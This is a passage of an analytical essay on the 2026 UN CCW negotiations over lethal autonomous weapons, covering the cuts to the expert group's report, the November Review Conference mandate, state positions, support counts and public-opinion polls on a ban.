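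Brazil thought a human's choice of target should not be enough to take a weapon outside the characterization. Someone might send a weapon after a specific truck without knowing what would be around it when the weapon arrived, so Brazil wanted the exclusion to depend on the circumstances of the attack as well. Israel replied that a person who picks the target has already made the critical judgement. The understanding that in den Bosch recorded concerns only who picked the targets.

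Sari first criticises the words "operating together". The 2024 draft referred to an "integrated combination", and the mid-2026 version, as Sari (2026) quotes it in a working paper, to "functionally integrated technological components". Under that wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the system. The chair maintained that "operating together" means the same. Sari doubts this, because sensors, analytical software and weapons on a network can work together much more loosely. One sensor may find a target today and another sensor may find one tomorrow, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

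His second criticism is that "capable" widens the category further. Read literally, the word could make a sensor part of a LAWS just because it might one day contribute to an autonomous attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, so they might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether states intended it.

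The first problem seems more serious for human control. If nobody can say beforehand which sensors and software make up the weapon, it is hard to decide who should understand it and who should be able to stop it. The paragraph allows for later changes and does not yet bind anyone, but the problem would become acute if states copied the text into a treaty.

### The final cuts

Robert in den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September and explained it in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026). He had deleted a paragraph under which states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called what remained "a minimum substantive basis"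 and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package. The American delegate said the main task left was to make sure the text stated the law accurately, which he considered a technical exercise.

The next day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' objections might prevent an agreement. That evening, Robert in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing talks past the deadline while keeping the official end date. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September.

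The Washington Post later described the last day, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan (2026) summarises its account in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In a closed meeting without cameras or civil society observers, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to rework the text. Other delegations had little more than half as many people, and the smaller ones struggled to keep up with the changes.

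Human Rights Watch lists most of what was cut. The report no longer refers to design and development, whereas the December text had required states to take its rules into account at both stages. This is a substantial loss because much of people's control during an attack depends on earlier engineering. A commander cannot recall a weapon that was not designed to receive a recall signal, whatever the rules on its use require.

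The scope also shrank from international law in general to IHL, according to Human Rights Watch. The chair describes the adopted standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase close to one in the CCW's preamble. This standard may be slightly wider than IHL because, as Portugal pointed out, human rights law also applies during wars. But it leaves out use by police, which worried the ICRC. The United States had argued that a reference to all international law might suggest that human control had a legal status it lacked. Turkey objected to bringing in law not designed for combat, and Russia also preferred to refer only to IHL.

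The cuts also removed ethical considerations, although India and Italy had supported keeping them. This leaves less in the text to support the view that a machine should never decide to kill, even lawfully. The December version also restated the Martens Clause, which refers to public conscience, and Human Rights Watch does not list that restatement among the deletions.

The July draft included four technical requirements that the December text had not mentioned: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Mexico welcomed three of them on 2 September, in United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), but all four were gone by the end of the week. The chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. That objection is strongest for explainability, since people could argue at length about what counts as an adequate explanation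 of a software decision. Predictability overlaps with the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects, so cutting it may have changed less. Traceability, in the sense of being able to reconstruct what a system did, would have helped investigators work out who was responsible for an unlawful strike.

The Washington Post also reported the removal of a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before a strike. This deletion is the hardest to match to the drafts. The December text contains no explicit requirement of this kind. In the nearest passage, a human assesses legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A weapon that waited for a person to approve every target would also not be a LAWS under paragraph 25. Human Rights Watch does not mention this deletion. The Post may have been describing the passage on legal assessment,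 or a later version of it.

The decisive meeting was closed, so there is no public record of why the United States or Russia wanted each cut, but their general reasons are clearer. The United States did not want a list of useful practices to become legal duties, especially since states have joined different treaties. This could explain why it opposed requirements that resemble parts of its own directive, which it can rewrite at any time. A week later, according to another United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. He called human control an important element in complying with IHL but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state, which would let a government judge its own compliance by a standard it had chosen.

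Turkey's delegate narrowed the text further before its adoption by stating for the record that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". She said that "must" in the report reflects only obligations that a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so by its own reading the report requires less of Turkey than of most other states. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument. Turkey's statement does not bind other governments, but it would make it difficult to claim later that the consensus proved a general duty of human control.

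### A "monumental result"?

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the text. Under the consensus rule, this means only that none of them objected.

Presenting the report a week later, in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". He said every delegation had made difficult concessions, but this was "not a loss", because the work would continue. The agreement was an achievement in that Russia, the United States and the states that want a treaty all accepted a characterization of LAWS and a text on control, after the group had failed to agree on substance several times since 2019.

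Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". She complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. But she also called the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted negotiations to be based on it. Human Rights Watch considers the report "significantly watered down" but sufficient for starting to negotiate. Austria and Human Rights Watch both want a treaty, so they have a reason to describe even a weak text as a usable basis for one.

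Panama's delegate regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France supported the report but listed matters that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Turkey had recorded its reading of a paragraph on that subject only hours before the group adopted the report, so the group may have cut or weakened the paragraph that evening.

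The ICRC had set out its minimum in August, before the cuts. It was willing to start negotiations on the July draft, although that draft did not ban weapons that target people. But it insisted that states retain the characterization, the prohibitions, the detailed measures on human control, and the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability. It called these requirements "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". The report adopted a month later has a characterization and prohibitions but does not require LAWS to be predictable or reliable, so it falls short of the ICRC's minimum.

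## State positions at the Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's September report left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The CCW's 128 states parties had to decide, by consensus, whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. After a final all-night session, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether that instrument would be binding.

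### Two timetables for a treaty

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they wanted 25 days of meetings over three sessions and a draft protocol before the end of that year. Negotiators would start from the elements that every state party had accepted in September. The proposal contained no bans or restrictions of its own, so no government would have to accept a new rule for the talks to begin.

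Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, suggested a slower timetable. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), Schialer's draft of 23 October provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol due by 2028. This added only five days of negotiation in total, but gave governments an extra year to consult their armed forces and lawyers.

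Magnus Løvold's newsletter has the most detailed account of the talks. But he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is hardly neutral about who was to blame for the result.

### The seven states and the ICRC

Governments had stated their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". She feared that without common rules, countries would interpret the law differently. Mexico argued that the gaps in the September report strengthened the case for negotiating, because they showed that states already knew which matters needed rules.

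The seven differed on some points. Brazil wanted a binding protocol and said that merely continuing the old mandate was unacceptable. Panama doubted that the GGE was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate, and suggested limiting it to five days of meetings if it continued without one. New Zealand favoured a binding instrument but was willing to be pragmatic about how to organise the talks. Belgium had also worked with France, Germany and Singapore on a paper about the available options, but none of those three joined the proposal of the seven.

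The ICRC's delegate said the GGE's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done." The ICRC argued that states had written the elements of an instrument and should now write the instrument itself. It still wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, but thought states could settle these questions during negotiations. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) justified the urgency by pointing to an arms race and the spread of autonomous weapons in current conflicts. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again called on states to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase the Geneva drafts no longer used.

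### Russia and the United States

Russia wanted the GGE to continue but said it "should remain a forum for discussions". It called the CCW the best platform and said talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Its delegate argued that existing law already applied in full and that LAWS could reduce harm in war. Russia's support for the forum is consistent with its opposition to new rules, because it can block them there under the consensus rule.

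The United States was less categorical in September. Its delegate said that the group needed more time to work out how IHL applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. He wanted a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. He also wanted governments to voluntarily share information about their own practice, which he said "would directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". The United States was therefore willing to work on some kind of instrument. At the conference, however, it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

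A software update can change what a weapon attacks, and the September report does not settle which updates require a fresh review. But it is not clear why states would have to answer such legal questions before negotiating. Norway's delegate recalled that the CCW's negotiating mandates on explosive remnants of war, in the early 2000s, had provided for specialists to meet alongside the negotiations. The same arrangement could have met much of the United States' concern about expertise, but not its objection to binding rules.

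### China, India and Israel

China's statement in September was only a few sentences long. In it, China supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and hoped the conference would agree on a mutually acceptable mandate. The statement did not specify whether the rules should be binding.

A working paper that China submitted to the GGE in 2022 proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. To be unacceptable, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and be able to learn and expand its own functions beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. Drones that circle in search of radars to attack would fall outside the ban if someone could call them back. China could therefore support a ban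 while opposing most of the prohibitions that campaigners want.

India wanted the group to have enough time to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". It suggested that states could use the meetings to discuss how they were applying the agreed elements at home. Its delegate said that countries face different security realities, and warned against stigmatising a technology or impeding legitimate research. India also opposed a second set of rules negotiated elsewhere. It was arguing for going slowly within the CCW, and did not rule out an eventual instrument.

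Israel said it was ready to continue "constructive discussion" under any mandate the parties chose. It stressed that the September report did not prejudge the nature of any future outcome, so nobody could treat Israel's acceptance of the report as consent to a treaty.

### The states in between

The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that would "command broad support" and preserve the consensus reached in September, but did not mention a binding instrument. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as did the United States. South Korea and Japan had emphasised in September that the major military powers should take part.

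Singapore explained this view most fully. Its delegate agreed that many would regard a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, and said Singapore shared that aspiration. But he thought a premature instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using LAWS did not join.

France said in September that the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. At the conference it called for a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany asked for "a meaningful instrument" and later backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Switzerland and Norway went further and wanted negotiations aimed at a binding instrument, but were open to including non-binding guidance.

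South Africa wanted "a clear negotiating mandate", a position close to that of the seven. But it warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, which was close to India's position.

Governments' positions were more varied than support for or opposition to a ban. Even the strongest supporters of a treaty mostly favoured the two-tier approach. Governments disagreed about when to start negotiating, how much of the result should be binding, and whether a treaty would be worth having without Russia and the United States. A government could want binding rules and still vote against an early treaty, or agree to negotiate without promising to be bound by the outcome.

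### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda before the conference reached any of this. On the eve of the opening, Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations, such as the European Union, speak. The delegates got around the veto by meeting informally, without observers, but had to cancel some formal meetings.

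*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, earlier in the week, a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states had backed a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

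On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few people seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols. The talks continued past the official 6 p.m. deadline. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said that evening, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

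During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the framework protocol for an ordinary protocol, then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". They then gave up the presumption too, which left something close to the hybrid that France had suggested.

At around 2 a.m., the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". According to Løvold, Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference ended shortly after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

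Delegates said privately among themselves that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow allowing them to accept any negotiations. That would explain why the Russians resisted a single verb for so long, though the lack of instructions could also have been an excuse to avoid concessions. The meeting was closed, so the public cannot check who objected to each phrase. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that negotiators spent hours on a few words.

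Russia's objections were enough to prevent a negotiating mandate. We don't know whether the other states would have agreed to one if Russia had dropped its objections, because other opponents of binding rules could rely on Russia to block the mandate without objecting themselves.

### A mandate without a legal form

The key words of the decision are easier to judge beside those of the GGE's two previous mandates, set out by GGE on LAWS and in a later United Nations document:

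- **2021:** "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures"
- **2023:** "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument"
- **2026:** "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

The verb chosen in 2026 had been used before, but the group now has to produce an instrument, whereas previously it only had to produce measures or elements. According to Jurist, the group will work in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the states parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

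A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention from the start. Losing the word "protocol" in Geneva therefore probably matters more than losing "negotiate", since any state can still object in 2028 to making the instrument binding.

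Under the consensus rule, supporters of a treaty could also veto a weak text. But doing so would leave no instrument at all, which would suit a government that wants no new rules.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the deal showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That assessment seems about right, since the group has a more definite task than before but no government has promised to accept any new obligation.

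### What the 76 and the 98 measure

Campaigners and diplomats have used several figures for the number of states that support them. One figure counts states willing to begin negotiations on the basis of the GGE chair's text. The women's peace organisation WILPF reported that this count rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties. By September the count was 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties.

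Much of this support came through joint statements. In September, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties to the CCW. Ireland's delegate said that a majority of the parties had called for negotiations, which is consistent with a count of 70 of the 128 parties. The other six supporting states were not parties, so they could help write a treaty elsewhere but had no say in a CCW decision.

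The second figure, 98 states, comes from the middle of the conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts them all as supporters in its headline. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. A government that is only open to the idea might insist on conditions the others would reject.

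The count of 76 states measures support for starting negotiations, while the count of 98, two months later, measures support for a legally binding result. The increase therefore doesn't show that 22 governments changed their minds. A state that wanted to negotiate a partly non-binding document might belong in the first count but not clearly in the second, and one that favoured binding rules in principle but thought it too early to negotiate might belong only in the second. Neither count measures how many states would ratify a treaty. Campaigners, who have an interest in showing momentum, published or promoted both counts, although the joint statements make the first fairly easy to check.

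### Votes in the General Assembly

The largest figures come from the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority. It has passed one on LAWS each year from 2023 to 2025:

| Resolution | Date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

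Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for another resolution on 29 October 2026. Given the date, this was probably the vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament before the full General Assembly does. The committee approved the previous year's draft with 156 votes.

Governments could vote for these resolutions without endorsing a ban. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second set up informal consultations in New York. Resolution 80/57 came closer to endorsing a treaty, because it called on CCW parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolutions are also not binding, so supporting one commits a government to little.

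The votes against the resolutions also need careful interpretation. The United States changed its position, voting for the first two resolutions and against the third. India voted against the first, although it supports continued talks in Geneva and mainly objects to a parallel process. About a third of the Assembly's members are not parties to the CCW, so its votes include many governments that had no part in the November 2026 decision.

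### A treaty made elsewhere

After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW. Chronicle.lu reports that some former military officers also thought states should be prepared to consider going outside the CCW. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the precedents for doing so.

In 1996, CCW parties strengthened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to agree on a ban within about a year, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. In 2006, the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway began a separate process in February 2007, and the participating states adopted a convention in May 2008.

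Both processes were quick because governments that opposed a ban could not block it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated among willing states would have the same advantage. It could ban weapons that target people and require predictability, both of which the need for consensus has kept out of the Geneva text. It might also influence countries that did not join. After the 1997 mine ban treaty, trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and for years several countries outside the treaty limited their own use of mines.

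The main objection to a treaty is that the states with the most powerful armies would probably not join. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have not joined either of the earlier treaties, and they include most of the states whose autonomous weapons are causing concern. The United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Some members have also left. In March 2026, ThePrint noted recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty over Russian threats. The countries leaving included Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states. A government whose army comes to depend on autonomous drones for defence against a stronger neighbour may be similarly reluctant to give them up.

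Autonomous weapons are also harder to define and inspect than mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them, but the same drone can be autonomous one day and not the next. This would make any treaty hard to verify, including a CCW protocol, so it isn't a reason to prefer one forum to the other. It does make it harder for a separate treaty to influence countries outside it, because they might not know when they were using a weapon it prohibited.

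South Africa warned against leaving the CCW, arguing that splitting the talks between several forums would deepen divisions. The warning carries particular weight because a South African diplomat chaired the conference that adopted the landmine treaty, which was negotiated outside the CCW. Supporters of a separate treaty can reply that Russia blocked negotiations within the CCW in November.

A third possibility is the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Other governments took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote within days. For autonomous weapons, the Assembly could organise the whole negotiation and let the United States and Russia take part without giving them a veto. The 163 votes in October suggest enough support to begin, but governments that vote for more talks may not sign the resulting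 treaty.

Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which offers a partial way around the consensus rule. Under it, a majority of the parties, numbering at least 18, can require a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties ready to negotiate in September would have been enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol as states adopted the convention, by consensus, so a single state could probably still block it.

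The new mandate makes all these options harder to use before 2028. Governments that hesitate to leave the CCW can argue that the group should finish its work first, and small delegations would struggle to attend two sets of negotiations at once. If the group produces a strong text and one or two states then refuse to make it binding, the others could take the draft to another forum, as they did with the arms trade treaty. The draft would be much less useful for that purpose if they spend the next two years weakening it to win over Russia and the United States.

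## Polls on a ban and the 2016 experiment that questioned them

Supporters of a treaty have cited public opinion since 2012, and most of the polls they cite found more people against autonomous weapons than in favour. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an experiment suggesting that this opposition depends a good deal on what people have just read about the weapons. Charli Carpenter, who had surveyed Americans on the subject in 2013, replied that he had not measured the public conscience.

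### How public opinion became a legal argument

The Martens Clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains a modern version. It places civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch took this to mean that a weapon can be unlawful even if it breaks no treaty or rule of customary law. The argument required evidence that the public conscience rejects fully autonomous weapons, and there was little in 2012. Human Rights Watch relied on a survey that Ronald Arkin, who supports developing such weapons, had helped conduct. More than half of the participants thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in open warfare or covert operations, but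 Arkin regarded the results as only descriptive because of the sample size. Human Rights Watch conceded there was no consensus, and asked states to consider these views when reviewing new weapons.

It also noted that the International Court of Justice had called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. The court wrote this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but did not conclude there that public conscience made every use of them unlawful.

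The clause can be read more narrowly, to mean that public conscience helps to form legal principles over time but an unfavourable poll does not make a weapon illegal. The 1899 wording, which openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* reproduces, refers to principles of international law "as they result from" custom, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience.

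Human Rights Watch was more careful in 2018, when it wrote that polls alone are not a sufficient measure of the public conscience. Its reasons were that the questions can influence the answers and that the answers may not reflect moral thinking. It therefore also counted the views of experts and governments. This position is more defensible, but it doesn't settle how much a poll should count when governments disagree with the result.

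### Carpenter's survey of Americans

Carpenter, who teaches at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to know whether people were as shocked by these weapons as Human Rights Watch had suggested. For her own research, she had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans two questions between 10 and 12 May 2013, less than three weeks after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched.

In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), respondents read that several nations were developing weapons able to "independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. Of the respondents, 55 per cent were opposed, 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were not sure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 39 per cent of the sample strongly opposed and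 10 per cent strongly in favour.

The other question was about a campaign for a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life". Fifty-three per cent supported the campaign, 19 per cent opposed it and 28 per cent were not sure. This comes close to a question about human control itself, but it does not specify what kind of involvement would be enough.

Critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter varied the wording at random. In the first question, half of the sample read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In the second, only half saw the phrase "killer robots". The answers were almost the same across wordings. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five or six percentage points, so it rules out only a large effect.

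*Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel in Carpenter's survey were opposed, as were 63 per cent of veterans. Campaigners have often repeated the first figure, but it is very uncertain. Fewer than 1 per cent of American adults are on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 that matched the population would include fewer than ten of them.

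Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) reports that supporters most often wanted to protect American troops, and many who were unsure leaned towards caution. One wrote, "I don't know enough about this subject to have a fully formed opinion", but thought they would probably be opposed. In a later article for Good Authority, Carpenter listed "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" among the four most common labels for opponents' comments. Very few people mentioned a robot uprising.

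These comments are better evidence about conscience than the percentages, because respondents came up with the reasons themselves. But Carpenter still had to classify the reasons, and she counted a wish to save American soldiers as self-interest and a wish to save foreign civilians as humanitarian, although many people would call both moral. She presented the results at the Geneva talks in 2014 as a consultant to Article 36, but said she took no position on the value of the Martens Clause.

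Films might have shaped these attitudes even if the label did not. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment published in 2018. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Among the keenest viewers, mentioning such films just before the question strengthened the association. This doesn't prove that the films caused the opposition, since people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways. Even if films did cause it, the opposition could still be reasonable, because a film can prompt someone to think about a real problem for the first time.

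### The Ipsos polls in more than 20 countries

Carpenter acknowledged that the drafters of the Martens Clause probably had world opinion in mind, whereas her sample was American. In January 2017, the research company Ipsos polled people in 23 countries about autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then commissioned two larger polls from Ipsos.

Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) gives the question used in the 2018 poll. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. They read that these would be capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike current drones, for which humans select the targets. Ipsos then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war".

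| Fieldwork | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure | Most opposed | Most in favour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% | Russia (69%), Peru (67%) | India (60%), China (47%) |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% | Turkey (78%), South Korea and Hungary (74%) | India (50%), Israel (41%) |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% | Sweden (76%), Turkey (73%) | India (56%) |

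Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* gives a sample of 11,500 adults for the 2017 poll. The sample grew to 18,795 in 2018 and 20,505 in the last poll. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports 62 per cent opposition in the last poll, rather than 61, and a smaller sample of nearly 19,000, possibly because its figures date from before the fieldwork was complete.

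After the 2018 poll, Human Rights Watch announced that public sentiment was "hardening", because opposition had risen by five points since 2017. The three countries added in 2018 do not explain the rise, since their average was also about 61 per cent. But the 2018 question added the word "lethal", which could easily account for a few points. The 2017 version, quoted in Mines Action Canada's *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems*, called the weapons only "autonomous weapons systems".

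Some countries changed far more than that between 2017 and 2018. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rises in China and Turkey. A quarter of Chinese adults seem unlikely to have formed a firm new conviction in under two years, so the new wording, its translation or the way respondents were recruited probably mattered, or else many people's views were weak to begin with. One of these polls is therefore a poor guide to what the public in any single country thinks.

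The averages also give every country the same weight, so Hungary counts for as much as India. Weighting the 2018 results by population lowers opposition to about 52 per cent and raises support to about 34 per cent, mainly because of India. Even the weighted figures do not quite represent world opinion, because Ipsos interviewed people online, and in India, China, Russia and several other countries its respondents were richer and better connected than the population as a whole.

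In 2018 and again in the last poll, 66 per cent of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line "because machines should not be allowed to kill". In 2018 that was about 40 per cent of all respondents. More than half of the opponents worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and over 40 per cent worried about technical failures. This is consistent with Carpenter's finding that many people object on moral grounds, but Ipsos supplied the list of reasons, and some people will choose an appealing moral reason from a list that they would not have thought of themselves.

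### The YouGov poll on a ban

People can oppose the use of a weapon without wanting a treaty against it. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whether their country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch reports that 73 per cent said yes, 13 per cent said no, and 14 per cent were unsure or preferred not to answer. Each country's sample had between 500 and 1,000 people, except Germany's, which had 2,047. Support was highest in Ireland (81 per cent) and the Netherlands (80 per cent), and lowest in Finland (60 per cent), where 28 per cent did not know.

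Six of these countries had also been in the 2018 Ipsos poll. In those six, an average of 67 per cent opposed the use of the weapons in 2018, and 75 per cent in 2019 wanted their country to work for a ban. The two companies recruit people differently, so the gap may mean little. But there is good reason to expect more people to support an international ban than to oppose the weapons' use, because a ban would apply to other countries' armies too. Someone might want their own army to have autonomous weapons if its enemies do and still prefer that nobody had them.

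The question mentions no drawbacks. A fairer version would have added that Russia and the United States might not join the ban. That wording might well have lowered support, though we can't tell by how much.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

These percentages are all out of date. The Carpenter, Ipsos and YouGov polls were taken before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when most people thought of autonomous weapons as something from the future. The Finnish figure is probably the most out of date, because Finland has since joined NATO and decided to leave the landmine treaty.

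In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 per cent of Americans opposed their country developing AI-based autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and 39 per cent were in favour. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 52 per cent of Americans were opposed and 24 per cent in favour. The higher support in 2025 may not mean that opinion changed, because the questions differed. Ipsos asked about anyone's use of the weapons, while Gallup asked about American development of them, which is easier for Americans to support.

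Several organisations polled Americans during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that 53 per cent of 1,976 adults surveyed on 25 February would let AI companies restrict how customers use their technology, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Another 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access. Of all respondents, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

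Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported the largest majority, with the public overwhelmingly favouring mandatory human oversight of autonomous weapons.

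These polls are current, but they measure opinion on autonomous weapons less directly than they seem to. The ITIF question combined the weapons with surveillance of Americans, which many people dislike for different reasons. It also asked who should set the limits. A respondent could think that the army needs autonomous weapons and still believe that a private company is free not to help build them.

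*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses a survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images of supply routes and suggesting targets for air strikes to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

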